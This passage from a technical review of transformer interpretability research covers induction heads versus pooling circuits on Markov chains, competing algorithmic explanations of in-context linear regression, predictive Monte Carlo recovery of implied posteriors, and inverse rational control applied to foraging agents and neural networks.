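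For each predictor, the researchers traced a network at a checkpoint where the network's forecasts were close to the predictor's. They then used ablations to identify the circuit and to distinguish 1-Gen from 1-Mem. In the 1-Gen circuit, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence and the first MLP turns the resulting frequencies into a forecast. The current state has almost no effect. In the 1-Mem circuit, the first layer computes the same average, but the two MLPs combine it with the current state to retrieve a memorized set of transition probabilities.

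Gibson and colleagues tested whether the circuits still worked after ablating the edges outside them. They expressed the circuits' errors as a fraction of the divergence expected from a uniform forecast and described these errors as "reasonably low". Removing any edge from a circuit increased the errors, while restoring one of the ablated edges reduced them only slightly.

With larger training sets (K = 64 and K = 128), the isolated 2-Mem circuit performed poorly, and the network needed many more edges to recover. Gibson and colleagues suggest that networks above K₁* develop extra dependencies between their components. This could explain the result at K = 128, but K = 64 is below their estimate of K₁*. Ablating one edge at a time may also have missed some connections. If two edges carry the same information, removing either one does little damage, so both appear unimportant.

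### Inside the induction head

The 2-Gen circuit is a statistical induction head, which uses both attention layers. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and copies that position's state into a separate part of the residual stream. In the sequence 3, 7, 3, 7, 3, 1, 3, the second position then holds "7, preceded by 3" and the third holds "3, preceded by 7".

In the second layer, the current state provides the query and the copied preceding states provide the keys. The last 3 in the sequence therefore matches the second, fourth and sixth positions, which are each preceded by a 3. The head averages the states at those positions (7, 7 and 1) to get two-thirds 7 and one-third 1, the observed frequencies of the states that follow 3. A later MLP converts these frequencies into a forecast. In the trained network, the states and pairs mostly passed through the first MLP before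 reaching the second attention layer. An induction head doesn't require this step, but the matching works the same way.

This average differs from the 2-Gen forecast. In the example, it gives state 7 a weight of 0.67, while 2-Gen gives it a probability of 0.23, because the 2-Gen formula adds one imaginary move to each of the ten states. The difference remains substantial at the end of a 256-state sequence, when each state has appeared about 25 times on average and the formula still gives 10/35 of the weight to a uniform forecast. The right correction depends on the number of matches, which a perfect average over the matches doesn't record. Slightly diffuse attention could preserve some of this information, because more of the attention falls on non-matching positions when there are fewer matches.

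### Recognising a chain by pooling

The 2-Mem circuit starts in the same way, with the first attention layer retrieving the preceding state. The first MLP then encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector, λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ). The second attention layer doesn't search for matches. It averages these vectors over the whole sequence:

φₙ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).

Gibson and colleagues call this average a *task vector* because it identifies the chain that produced the sequence. The second MLP combines φₙ with the current state to produce the forecast. They call the whole arrangement an *encoder-pool-decoder* circuit.

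The formula for 2-Mem suggests why averaging works. The probability of a sequence under a training chain is a product of transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per transition. If one entry of λ held each transition's log-probability under that chain, the average of that entry multiplied by the number of transitions would give the chain's log-likelihood. Every transition counts as evidence, whereas an induction head uses only the transitions from the current state, which is enough for 2-Gen.

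The encoding λ(a, b) must be nonlinear. If it were the sum of one vector for a and another for b, the pairs (3, 7) and (7, 3) would have the same total as (3, 3) and (7, 7), even though the first two pairs suggest that the chain alternates and the last two suggest that it stays in the same state. Averaging would preserve only the frequencies of single states, so the network needs the first MLP as well as the attention layers.

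Patching provided the most direct evidence for the circuit. Gibson and colleagues took the output of the second attention layer on a sequence from chain A and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from chain B. The network then used chain A's transition probabilities, but for the current state in B's sequence. With an ideal induction head as the second layer, the patch would instead have carried over the states that followed A's current state. The patch also worked at K = 64 and K = 128, where the isolated circuit had performed poorly. The pooling account may therefore be correct at those values too, even if the traced circuit is missing some connections.

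The task vector could contain either the identity of the chain or a compressed table of transition frequencies. Gibson and colleagues trained linear probes to decode each from the task vector, and compared them with probes on vectors optimised to encode one or the other. The transformer's vectors encoded the chain's identity when K was small enough for the width of the network. They never encoded the transition frequencies better than vectors optimised only to identify the chain.

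### What sets the first threshold

Near K₁*, small differences between training runs determine whether a network develops an induction head during training. At K = 94, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same chains from different starting weights. Some developed one early, and the others still had not after 50,000 training steps.

They explain this as a race between circuits. Suppose the network's forecast is

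θ × (2-Gen forecast) + (1 − θ) × (1-Mem forecast).

Training raises θ when the 2-Gen circuit predicts better and lowers it when the 1-Mem circuit does. The learning signal is proportional to θ for the 2-Gen circuit and to 1 − θ for the 1-Mem circuit, so the circuit that gets ahead first also learns faster, while the other stalls. The induction head takes about the same time to form at any K above the threshold, but memorization takes longer with more chains, so once K is large enough, the induction head forms first.

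Another possible explanation is that training favours whichever predictor has the lower loss. The loss of an ideal 1-Mem predictor rises with K and eventually exceeds that of 2-Gen. To test the race explanation, Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of attention to the preceding state, to a tenth of its normal rate. This roughly doubled K₁* without changing the network's computation or the losses of the ideal predictors, so the relative losses can't determine the threshold by themselves. In a second test, they gave the second MLP the true identity of each chain, which sped up memorization and raised K₁* about tenfold. This test is weaker evidence because it also gave the network information it would otherwise have had to infer.

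Park and colleagues' results fit the same account. When they made the network four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many training chains before 2-Gen appeared. They suggest that a wider network memorizes faster because it has more parameters to store the chains in. With only two states per chain, memorization was so easy that 2-Gen almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. Another account, based on a tradeoff between each predictor's simplicity and its loss, draws on a wider set of tasks.

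### Why the induction head forms abruptly

The two parts of an induction head each seem useless alone. Copying the preceding state doesn't help until the second layer uses the copy, and the second layer has nothing to match until the first layer makes it. This suggests that training should have trouble starting. To find out how it starts, Gibson and colleagues reduced the network to a simpler model in which two numbers, δ (the strength of attention to the preceding state) and β (the strength of matching), control most of the learning.

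They found that weak correlations in the data push both numbers in the right direction. δ is pushed because a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. Averaged over the random chains, the probability is 0.108, compared with 0.1 by chance. The excess comes from chains that tend to stay where they are, since a chain that has stayed once is likely to stay again. Attending to the preceding state therefore improves the prediction a little even before any matching occurs.

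A similar correlation pushes β up. When both numbers are large enough, the loss drops sharply. If only the interaction between the two parts drove learning, neither number would get this initial push.

Gibson and colleagues tested the theory by resampling the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removed the direct push on δ. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time rather than linearly, while β still grew steadily. The theory also predicts how the duration of the 1-Gen stage changes with sequence length. That prediction held for a fuller transformer with simple relative position scores and ordinary gradient descent, but failed when the network used rotary position encodings. The study's main transformer used these encodings and a different optimiser, AdamW, so the theory doesn't reliably predict the timing of that network's stages.

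### Transient generalization and the second threshold

Between the two thresholds, the induction head forms first but doesn't last. The network reaches 2-Gen and predicts new chains well, then gets worse at them as further training moves it towards 2-Mem, a pattern called *transient generalization*. The loss on the training chains keeps falling throughout, because 2-Mem predicts them better than 2-Gen does, so someone who watched only the training loss could miss the change. Gibson and colleagues describe transient generalization as a form of overfitting, although the network memorizes the set of chains rather than individual sequences, which are usually new at every step.

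An ideal memorizing predictor would have a lower training loss than 2-Gen at any K, so some other limit must explain why a network stays with 2-Gen. Gibson and colleagues measured the time between the appearance of 2-Gen and when the network's training loss fell below 2-Gen's. This time grew roughly in proportion to 1/(K₂* − K)², and the fit gave K₂* ≈ 7,000. They also counted how many training chains the network predicted better than 2-Gen. When trained on more than about 256 chains, the network memorized only some of them, and the fraction memorized declined in a straight line that would reach zero at about 5,000 chains. Both figures are extrapolations, but they are reasonably consistent.

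The proposed cause is limited capacity. Gibson and colleagues built a minimal version of the memorizing circuit, with no induction head, and varied its parts to find out which one was responsible. Adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed the number of chains at which memorization stopped being worthwhile. Removing a layer from the decoder reduced that number about tenfold, and enlarging the task vector increased it greatly. The bottleneck therefore seems to be more in turning a task vector into the right transition probabilities than in recognising the chain.

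### Two circuits for the same forecast

The minimal model also complicates the link between predictors and circuits. When Gibson and colleagues trained it on enough chains, its loss on both familiar and new chains approached that of 2-Gen, provided that the task vector had about 100 or more entries. Ten states have 100 possible transitions, so a vector of that size can hold the frequency of each one. The decoder can then read off the frequencies for the current state, and the circuit generalizes optimally without matching.

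The full transformer could also work without an induction head. Gibson and colleagues ruled one out by forcing the second attention layer to attend uniformly, and the network still went through all four phases when its residual stream had about 100 entries. A close match to 2-Gen therefore doesn't identify the circuit, because it could come from either an induction head or pooling. The researchers could tell which one their original network used only by looking at its attention and ablating its edges.

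The same architecture can implement either predictor, depending on how many chains it is trained on. With few chains, the minimal model memorized them even when the task vector was large enough to hold a full table of transition frequencies, so the vector's size also doesn't determine what the pooling circuit does.

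## In-context linear regression: similar predictions from different algorithms

In the Markov chain experiments, an induction head and a pooling circuit could give the same prediction. This ambiguity is greater in linear regression, where several textbook algorithms reach the same answer and a transformer could in principle run any of them. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers proposed several of these algorithms in turn as the mechanism, at first mostly by comparing their predictions with the transformer's.

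### The task and its Bayesian answer

Each training sequence has its own hidden weight vector w, with d entries. Input vectors x₁, x₂, … are drawn at random, and each has the output yᵢ = w·xᵢ, sometimes with noise added. The network receives these pairs and predicts the output for a new input x*. Because w changes with every sequence, the network has to estimate w from the examples. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) used a version with d = 20, inputs and weights from a standard Gaussian distribution, and no noise.

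Training usually minimises squared error, which rewards a network for predicting the mean of the posterior predictive distribution. To derive that mean, suppose the entries of w are Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². Let X be the matrix with one input per row, and y the vector of outputs. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | X, y) ∝ exp(−‖y − Xw‖²/2σ²) × exp(−‖w‖²/2τ²).

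The exponent is quadratic in w, so this distribution is Gaussian and its mean lies at its peak. The peak is where ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖² is smallest. Setting the gradient to zero gives

ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

and the prediction is ŵ·x*. Statisticians call this *ridge regression*. The ratio σ²/τ² pulls the weights towards zero, more strongly when the examples are noisy. As the noise vanishes, the formula approaches *ordinary least squares*, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error. If several weight vectors fit equally well, the limit picks the shortest.

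Large transformers come close to this reference. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) varied the noise and the prior variance and compared the networks' predictions with those of ridge regression under different penalties. The Bayesian penalty fitted best in every case.

### Which inputs separate the algorithms

Ridge regression specifies an answer, and a network could compute or approximate it in several ways. *Gradient descent* starts from w = 0 and repeatedly moves w in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest:

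w ← w + ηXᵀ(y − Xw),

where η is the step size. *Newton's iteration* builds an approximate inverse M of the matrix S = XᵀX and uses w = MXᵀy:

M ← 2M − MSM.

It is a *second-order* method because it takes account of how the slope of the error changes as w moves.

In a direction where S has eigenvalue λ, a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of the error remains after k gradient steps. Each Newton iteration squares the remaining fraction. If Newton's method starts from M = ηI, k iterations give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps, whatever the data. No test of the final predictions could therefore distinguish three Newton iterations from eight gradient steps.

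Other comparisons depend on the inputs. Take σ² = 0.25, τ² = 1 and two contexts that the weights (1, 1) fit exactly. The even context has inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) with outputs 2 and 2. The uneven context has inputs (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) with outputs 2 and 0.5. With a step size of 1/4.25, the algorithms give these weights:

| Algorithm | Even context | Uneven context |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | (0.94, 0.94) | (0.94, 0.50) |
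| Ordinary least squares | (1.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 1.00) |
| 1 gradient step | (0.94, 0.94) | (0.94, 0.06) |
| 11 gradient steps | (1.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 0.49) |
| 4 Newton iterations | (1.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 0.62) |

A single gradient step matches ridge regression perfectly on the even context but not on the uneven one, where it hardly moves the weight for the direction with little data. Eleven steps come within 0.06 of ridge regression on every weight in both contexts. Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, so a close match to ridge regression doesn't show that a network computes the ridge formula.

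### From gradient descent to second-order methods

Akyürek and colleagues first proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can perform one gradient step with a width proportional to d, or update the exact ridge solution for one new example with a width proportional to d². They then trained networks of different depths on noise-free problems with d = 8 and compared their predictions on contexts with fewer than eight examples. Many weight vectors fit such contexts exactly, so different algorithms can give different answers.

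The predictions of one-layer networks were closest to those of a single gradient step, although the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which is the Bayesian solution when the data has no noise. The intermediate networks behaved as though the data contained noise. They might have been applying a ridge penalty, but as the early-stopping example suggests, an iterative algorithm that ran out of layers could leave similar errors.

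On a problem with d = 4, probes of the networks' internal activations could recover Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. This order fits both constructions, since both compute Xᵀy first. But recovering these quantities required a nonlinear read-out, whereas the constructions store them linearly. The networks also came close to ridge regression with widths of only 16 for d = 8 and 32 for d = 16, well below d², so they probably did not use the exact ridge update that the proof describes.

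Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, made a more specific proposal. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step predicts

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x*).

An attention head without the softmax function can compute this sum directly. The new input x* supplies the query, the earlier inputs supply the keys and their outputs supply the values. Each further layer can perform another step. Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks made only of attention layers on simple regression tasks and found strong evidence that training arrives at this construction. Deeper networks learned an accelerated version, called GD++.

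In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) challenged this account for full transformers. They trained a 12-layer network on noise-free problems with d = 20 and up to 40 examples. Then they froze it and trained a new read-out for every layer, which gave predictions that became more accurate from layer to layer. For each layer, they found the number of gradient steps or Newton iterations that produced errors most similar to that layer's.

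From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the model grew exponentially over these layers, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Both algorithms eventually reach the same answer, but the comparison could distinguish them by their speed across layers.

A second test used inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, with new directions for every sequence. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these problems. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, as it did when the variance was equal in all directions. The transformer has only twelve layers, so its mechanism cannot be plain gradient descent at one step per layer.

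That leaves more than one candidate algorithm. BFGS, which also estimates curvature, matched the layers at a steady rate too, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. Their theoretical construction needs k + 8 layers for k Newton iterations, so a 12-layer network could run only four. The trained network matched 21, so it must be doing something other than this construction. The dispute is also partly about what to call the algorithms, since Fu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Vladymyrov and others that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's iteration and converge as fast.

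All of this evidence comes from predictions and read-outs. It rules out some algorithms but doesn't identify the weights that carry out the computation. Neither the layer matching nor the probing involved intervening on the intermediate quantities.

### Positive and negative heads in one softmax layer

A smaller network can be explained more completely. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained a single layer of softmax attention, with no MLP, on 40 noisy examples with d = 5. The trained weights had such a simple pattern that two numbers per head fully describe how the network makes predictions. One number scales the similarity score xᵢ·x* before the softmax, and the other scales the head's output.

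With two heads, one had positive values for both numbers and the other had negative values of almost the same size. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the attention weights that the softmax produces from the scores γxᵢ·x* and −γxᵢ·x*, the prediction is

μ(Σ aᵢyᵢ − Σ bᵢyᵢ).

The positive head attends more to examples that resemble the new input, and the negative head attends more to those that point the opposite way. In the trained network, γ was about 0.127 and μ about 3.50. For such a small γ, the attention weights are nearly linear in the scores. Writing x̄ for the average input and L for the number of examples,

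aᵢ ≈ (1/L)[1 + γ(xᵢ − x̄)·x*] and bᵢ ≈ (1/L)[1 − γ(xᵢ − x̄)·x*].

Subtracting the heads cancels the constant part and leaves

(2μγ/L) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)·x*.

This is one gradient step from zero, with the average input subtracted from each example. He et al. call it *debiased gradient descent*. The step size is 2μγ, or about 0.887, and their theoretical optimum is 1/(1 + 1.1 × 5/40), or 0.879. A single-head network has no second head to cancel the constant part, and it learned a different rule, a weighted average of past outputs, which predicted less accurately. Networks with more than two heads learned nearly the same predictor as the two-head network.

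They also replaced the exponential function in the softmax with others that are roughly linear near zero, such as 1 + tanh(x), and trained the networks again. The opposing heads reappeared, and the effective step size stayed between 0.88 and 1.01. This supports the explanation that the heads use the linear part of the function.

The paper describes the error as close to the Bayes risk, up to a constant factor. In its setting, with a noise variance of 0.1 and weights whose squared lengths average 1, its approximate loss formula gives debiased gradient descent a squared error of about 0.22, while ridge regression would have an error of about 0.11. Unavoidable noise accounts for 0.1 of each figure. The remaining error is about 0.121 for gradient descent and 0.014 for ridge regression, so gradient descent's is more than eight times as large.

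One gradient step therefore works better as a constrained reference for this network than as an approximation to the ideal, because a single layer can do little to correct for uneven inputs. He and colleagues found the mechanism in the weights, then used the comparison with ridge regression to measure how much accuracy the simpler algorithm loses. Because the formula covers the network's entire output, it is much stronger evidence than a match between error curves. The formula doesn't extend to Fu and colleagues' 12-layer network, where later layers can revise the result.

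### When memorizing would be optimal

So far, every sequence has had a new weight vector. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew M weight vectors before training and reused them throughout. The memorizing predictor, which is again the Bayesian answer for the training distribution, averages the stored vectors, weighting each w⁽ᵐ⁾ in proportion to exp(−‖y − Xw⁽ᵐ⁾‖²/2σ²). The generalizing predictor is ridge regression.

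The memorizing predictor and ridge regression can give similar predictions after a short context even when they differ widely after a longer one. Suppose there is one input dimension, the two training weights are 0.5 and 2, and σ² is 0.25. After a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, the memorizing predictor gives the two weights probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, so its estimate of the weight is their average, 0.77. Ridge regression's estimate is 0.80. After four identical examples, the memorizing predictor's estimate is close to 0.5, while ridge regression's is 0.94.

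Aswadi and colleagues review and reproduce the result. They report that networks trained on few tasks follow the memorizing predictor. Above a threshold of task diversity, networks shift towards ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor would still have lower expected training loss. At intermediate diversity, some networks show the transient generalization described for Markov chains.

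"Non-Bayesian" in the title is relative to the prior of the training data. Networks above the threshold come close to the Bayesian answer for the wider distribution from which the training tasks were drawn. As with the Markov chains, limited capacity or the order in which circuits form could explain why the networks missed the optimum for their training data. The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right or which algorithm the networks use. A network whose predictions follow ridge regression above the threshold could be using Newton's iteration, many gradient steps or something else.

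### Different beliefs with the same average

In July 2026, Aswadi and colleagues raised a more basic objection to these comparisons. Two very different posteriors can give identical average predictions, so the squared distance between a network's predictions and a reference's may not show which posterior the network represents.

In their example, w has two entries and the only observation is the input (1, 1) with output 1. One reference has a Gaussian prior, and the other has a *spike-and-slab* prior, which gives each entry a substantial chance of being exactly zero. Both posteriors have a mean of (0.5, 0.5), so the two references give the same average prediction for any new input.

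The shapes differ because the observation fixes only the sum of the two entries, at about 1, and the priors give different probabilities to the pairs with that sum. The Gaussian posterior spreads along the line of these pairs and is densest in the middle. If each entry under the spike-and-slab prior is zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise comes from a standard Gaussian, then, ignoring the noise, the posterior puts about 48% of its probability on (1, 0), 48% on (0, 1) and the rest along the line. For the new input (1, −1), both predictions average 0, but the Gaussian posterior gives a single broad peak around 0, while the spike-and-slab posterior gives two peaks, near 1 and −1.

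The match depends on the symmetry of the observation. If the input had been (2, 1) with output 1, the Gaussian posterior mean would be (0.40, 0.20) and the spike-and-slab mean about (0.22, 0.56). Researchers could therefore distinguish these two priors with existing methods by using more varied prompts. The objection applies most strongly to studies that average a squared difference over a limited set of prompts, or that use networks trained to output only a mean.

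### Predictive Monte Carlo

To recover a whole posterior, Aswadi and colleagues use *predictive Monte Carlo*, the method behind their coin-flipping test. For linear regression, it works as follows:

1. Give the network a prompt, such as eight input–output pairs.
2. Draw a new input from the standard Gaussian distribution, and draw its output at random from the network's forecast.
3. Add the new pair to the context and repeat, here for 56 pairs.
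4. Fit ordinary least squares to all 64 pairs. The result is one sample of w.
5. Start again from the original prompt, 100 times in all. The samples approximate the posterior that the network's forecasts imply.

Starting without a prompt gives the implied prior instead. The method needs a full forecast distribution, so these networks learned, using log loss, a probability for each of 256 intervals covering the possible outputs.

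Infinitely long continuations would determine w exactly, but finite ones leave some error. With 64 pairs, d = 8 and σ² = 0.25, the typical least-squares error is about 0.07 per weight, so the samples would have some spread even if the network were certain of w.

Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of task: linear regression, draws from urns with 12 possible outcomes, and ten-state Markov chains. With few training tasks (eight for the first two families and four for the chains), the implied priors matched the training sets, and prompts from training tasks produced posteriors that matched the memorizing predictor's. As the number of tasks grew, the posteriors moved towards the generalizing predictor's in all three families. On urn prompts with only 16 draws, this change was visible in the posteriors but not in the forecasts.

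The Markov chain results matched the references less closely. The paper suggests that 90 free transition probabilities are hard to recover and that the network is small for the task. It also notes that its references leave out the evidence from the first state. The estimator probably adds to the mismatch. It adds one imaginary transition to every count, and each state appears only about 40 times in a continuation of 400 steps. About a fifth of the estimate's weight therefore goes to a uniform distribution, so a true transition probability of 0.6 would come out near 0.5 even if the network were perfect.

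When a network trained on eight linear regression tasks received a prompt from a new task, its implied posterior differed from those of both the memorizing and the generalizing reference models. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network has some other posterior on unfamiliar prompts or the method fails there.

The method assumes that when the network continues its own output, its forecasts behave, at least in the long run, like forecasts for data whose order doesn't matter. For Markov chains, it assumes instead that a sequence's probability depends only on its first state and its transition counts, and that every state keeps recurring. A perfect Bayesian predictor for these tasks meets these conditions automatically, but a trained network might not, and the paper does not verify them. If the samples match a known posterior, that is good evidence that the method worked. Without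 a match, that evidence is missing, so it matters whether the conditions hold.

Predictive Monte Carlo also uses only forecasts, but it gets more information from them by extending each prompt into many longer contexts. Two networks with the same forecasts in every context would produce the same posterior, even if one used Newton's iteration and the other used gradient descent.

### Whether the forecasts imply a belief at all

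One consequence of these assumptions is easier to test. If the order of the data doesn't matter, the current forecast should equal the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by their current probabilities. A sequence of forecasts with this property is a *martingale*. For example, after the coin flips 1, 1, 0, 0, the Bayesian reference's forecast is 0.5. The next forecast is 4/7 after a 1 and 3/7 after a 0, which average to 0.5.

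Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this property in language models in *Is in-context learning in large language models Bayesian? A martingale perspective*. Aswadi and colleagues report that the paper found violations in the models' in-context forecasts. A model that violates the property cannot be an exact Bayesian predictor that treats the examples as interchangeable. It might still use a prior under which order matters, which would be reasonable for a model trained on text.

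Later work has tested *TabPFN*, a transformer that makes predictions from small tables of data. Aswadi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nagler and Rügamer that found violations in TabPFN too. Ng and others checked a weaker condition, that the expected change in the forecast shrinks to zero. TabPFN also violated this condition, yet the posteriors they obtained from it were stable, and their uncertainty ranges contained the true values about as often as they should. Fortini and others (2026) tested a condition on the total expected change, but the test needed so many simulations that the result was inconclusive. A test of a still weaker version gave positive results for a small coin-flip transformer but was inconclusive for TabPFN.

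Passing the test is weak evidence about the mechanism. The imaginary coin network that halves the weight of each older flip is a martingale, even though its forecasts depend on the order of the flips. After 1, 1, 0, 0, it forecasts a one with probability 0.2. A one would raise this forecast to 0.613 and a zero would lower it to 0.097, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.2. If the network kept generating flips from its own forecasts, its forecast would eventually settle at 0 or 1, because a long enough run of identical flips becomes self-sustaining. Predictive Monte Carlo would then attribute to the network an 80% belief that the coin always gives zeros and a 20% belief that it always gives ones, although the network only computes a running average that gives recent flips more weight.

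## Foraging agents and urn tasks: fitting the reference to the network

Most of the references so far came from the task alone. When a network differed from one, researchers looked for the cause in the network or its training. They can also ask which assumptions or costs would make the network's behaviour optimal. A *fitted reference* is a normative model whose assumptions or costs researchers estimate from the network's own behaviour. With it, they can describe the gap between the network and the task-derived reference as specific errors, such as underestimating how often food appears. The hidden cost that made the long waits of foraging rats and mice optimal came from this kind of reasoning.

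### Inferring a forager's assumptions from its choices

*Inverse rational control* is a method for estimating such assumptions. It treats an agent as rational in that it does what is best according to its own model of the task, though that model may be wrong. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tried the method on a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a colour on the box gives an unreliable hint about whether food is inside. The animal can walk between the boxes, rest in the middle for a small reward, or press a button to open its current box. Walking and pressing reduce its total reward, so constant pressing is a poor strategy.

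Because the animal can't see the food, it has to act on a belief b, the probability that a box contains food. Without a hint, the belief changes at each step to

b′ = (1 − q)b + p(1 − b),

where p is the chance that food appears in an empty box and q is the chance that existing food disappears. A hint then shifts the belief by Bayes' rule. An animal with the wrong p or q will make consistent mistakes.

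To see what the method has to separate, suppose there is only one box, food stays until the animal takes it (q = 0), and food appears with probability 0.1 per step. If the animal has gone n steps without hints since emptying the box, its belief that the box contains food should be 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If food is worth 1, an animal that ignores longer-term rewards will press as soon as this belief exceeds the penalty for pressing.

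| Animal | Assumed p | Cost of pressing | Presses if no hint comes | Presses after a strong hint at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.10 | 0.50 | Step 7 | Step 2 |
| Pessimistic | 0.05 | 0.50 | Step 14 | Step 2 |
| Reluctant | 0.10 | 0.75 | Step 14 | Step 4 |

The hint in the last column is ten times as likely when the box contains food as when it is empty. Without hints, the pessimistic and reluctant animals behave identically, so no amount of data could distinguish a wrong belief from a high cost. With the hint, their behavior differs by only two steps.

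For each candidate set of assumptions and costs, the full method also computes Q(b, a), the discounted future reward that the agent would expect from taking action a when its belief is b. Real choices vary, so the method gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q(b, a)/τ). When τ is small, the agent nearly always takes the best action. For example, if τ = 0.1 and the agent has two actions whose Q values differ by 0.2, it would choose the better one 88% of the time.

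The researcher starts with a guess at the agent's assumptions and costs and uses it to estimate the agent's beliefs from its observations and actions. She then adjusts the assumptions and costs to make the actions more probable given those beliefs. She repeats these two steps until the fit stops improving, though a better fit may exist elsewhere. The method requires that she see the same hints as the agent and that the agent know the structure of the task, though it may have the wrong numbers.

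Wu and colleagues report that they recovered the internal model and rewards of simulated agents that foraged suboptimally. They had built the agents, so they could compare the recovered values with the true ones. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to continuous tasks. In its simulations, the error in the recovered parameters fell roughly with the square root of the number of recorded trajectories.

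These tests leave out agents that don't update beliefs. An animal that presses every 14 steps whatever happens has no belief about food, but the method would still return values for p and the cost of pressing. It would also imply that the animal considers the hints worthless.

### Looking for the beliefs in a network's activity

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) used the method to study a neural network's internal activity. In the abstract of a talk on the work, Pitkow describes training the network on a generalised version of a widely used foraging task. The researchers fitted a rational model to the network's behaviour, which gave them an estimated belief at every time step. They then looked in the network's activity for these beliefs, the way they change and the actions that follow from them.

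Changes in belief are a stricter test than the beliefs alone, because a probe can recover quantities that a network doesn't use. In Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow says that researchers gain confidence when they see the modelled thoughts and their neural representations change in parallel. In the one-box example, if the activity at one step corresponds to a belief of 0.40, the activity at the next should correspond to 0.46 (0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60), unless a hint arrives.

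The researchers report that the method recovered the agent's internal model and preferences and "found neural computations consistent with that rational model". HealthExec's *Neural network simulates rational thought processes* quotes this passage from their paper.

However, activity that changes in parallel with the belief does not confirm that the network computes the belief. In the one-box example without hints, the belief depends only on the number of steps since the last opening, so a network that merely counted steps would show the same pattern. Hints help distinguish the two because they change the belief but not the count. Patching would be a more direct test. If a researcher inserted the activity from just after a strong hint, a network that acts on a belief about food should open the box sooner.

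### Whether every behaviour is optimal for something

Researchers can also start from neural responses instead of actions. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, treat each neuron as an agent that decides when to fire. They assume that the neurons maximise the average reward of the network's states, minus a cost for the information that each neuron's responses carry about its inputs. From the network's activity, they infer the reward. For a network without external input, the reward of a state is, apart from its scale and an added constant,

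Σ ln [P(σᵢ | all other neurons) / P(σᵢ)], summed over neurons i,

where σᵢ records whether neuron i is firing or silent.

Suppose two neurons each fire half the time and are in the same state 90% of the time. The states where they agree get a reward of 2 ln(0.9/0.5), or about 1.18, and the states where they differ get 2 ln(0.1/0.5), or about −3.22. According to the formula, the network's goal is for the neurons to agree. The formula assigns this goal to any network with these statistics, whether something optimised it or someone connected the neurons by accident.

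The same problem affects fitted references in general. If a network makes forecasts, multiplying its successive forecasts gives a probability for every possible sequence, and the network is exactly optimal for data drawn from that distribution. This is true even of the imaginary coin network that halves the weight of each older flip.

A decision rule is dominated if some other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some. The statistician Abraham Wald proved in his *complete class theorem* that, under fairly general conditions, every rule that is not dominated is either optimal for some prior or a limit of rules that are. If the researcher can also choose the rewards, dominated rules become optimal too, because she can reward whatever the agent did.

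Psychologists have raised this objection to models of people. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, criticised Bayesian models that take too little account of psychological mechanisms and the actual environment. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argued that researchers can adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities after seeing the data until a model fits. They added that such models rarely predict better than simpler non-Bayesian ones.

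The usual reply is that the evidence for a fitted reference comes from results that weren't used to fit it. A distribution built by multiplying a network's own forecasts has no such evidence, since it only restates those forecasts. But if a model with a few adjustable parameters correctly predicts behaviour in a new condition, or an internal variable that researchers then find, that counts as evidence because the prediction could have been wrong.

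Chalk and colleagues ran a test of this kind in simulation. They optimised a network of eight neurons to fire exactly two spikes for one input and six for the other. The reward they inferred from its activity was nonzero only in those states. They then used this inferred reward to predict how the neurons' responses should change when one input became rarer or when they removed cells. The predictions became more accurate with more data. Because they compared the predictions with the optimal responses under the new conditions, the test shows that the method can identify the goal of a network that optimises. A network connected by accident wouldn't adapt in the predicted way, and only experiments can show which kind a real circuit is.

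By the same standard, the fit to the foraging network's behaviour is weak evidence on its own. The match with its activity is stronger evidence, because the researchers had estimated the beliefs from behaviour. However, they still had to fit a read-out from activity to beliefs, which may have hidden some of the errors.

### Weighing two predictors by loss and complexity

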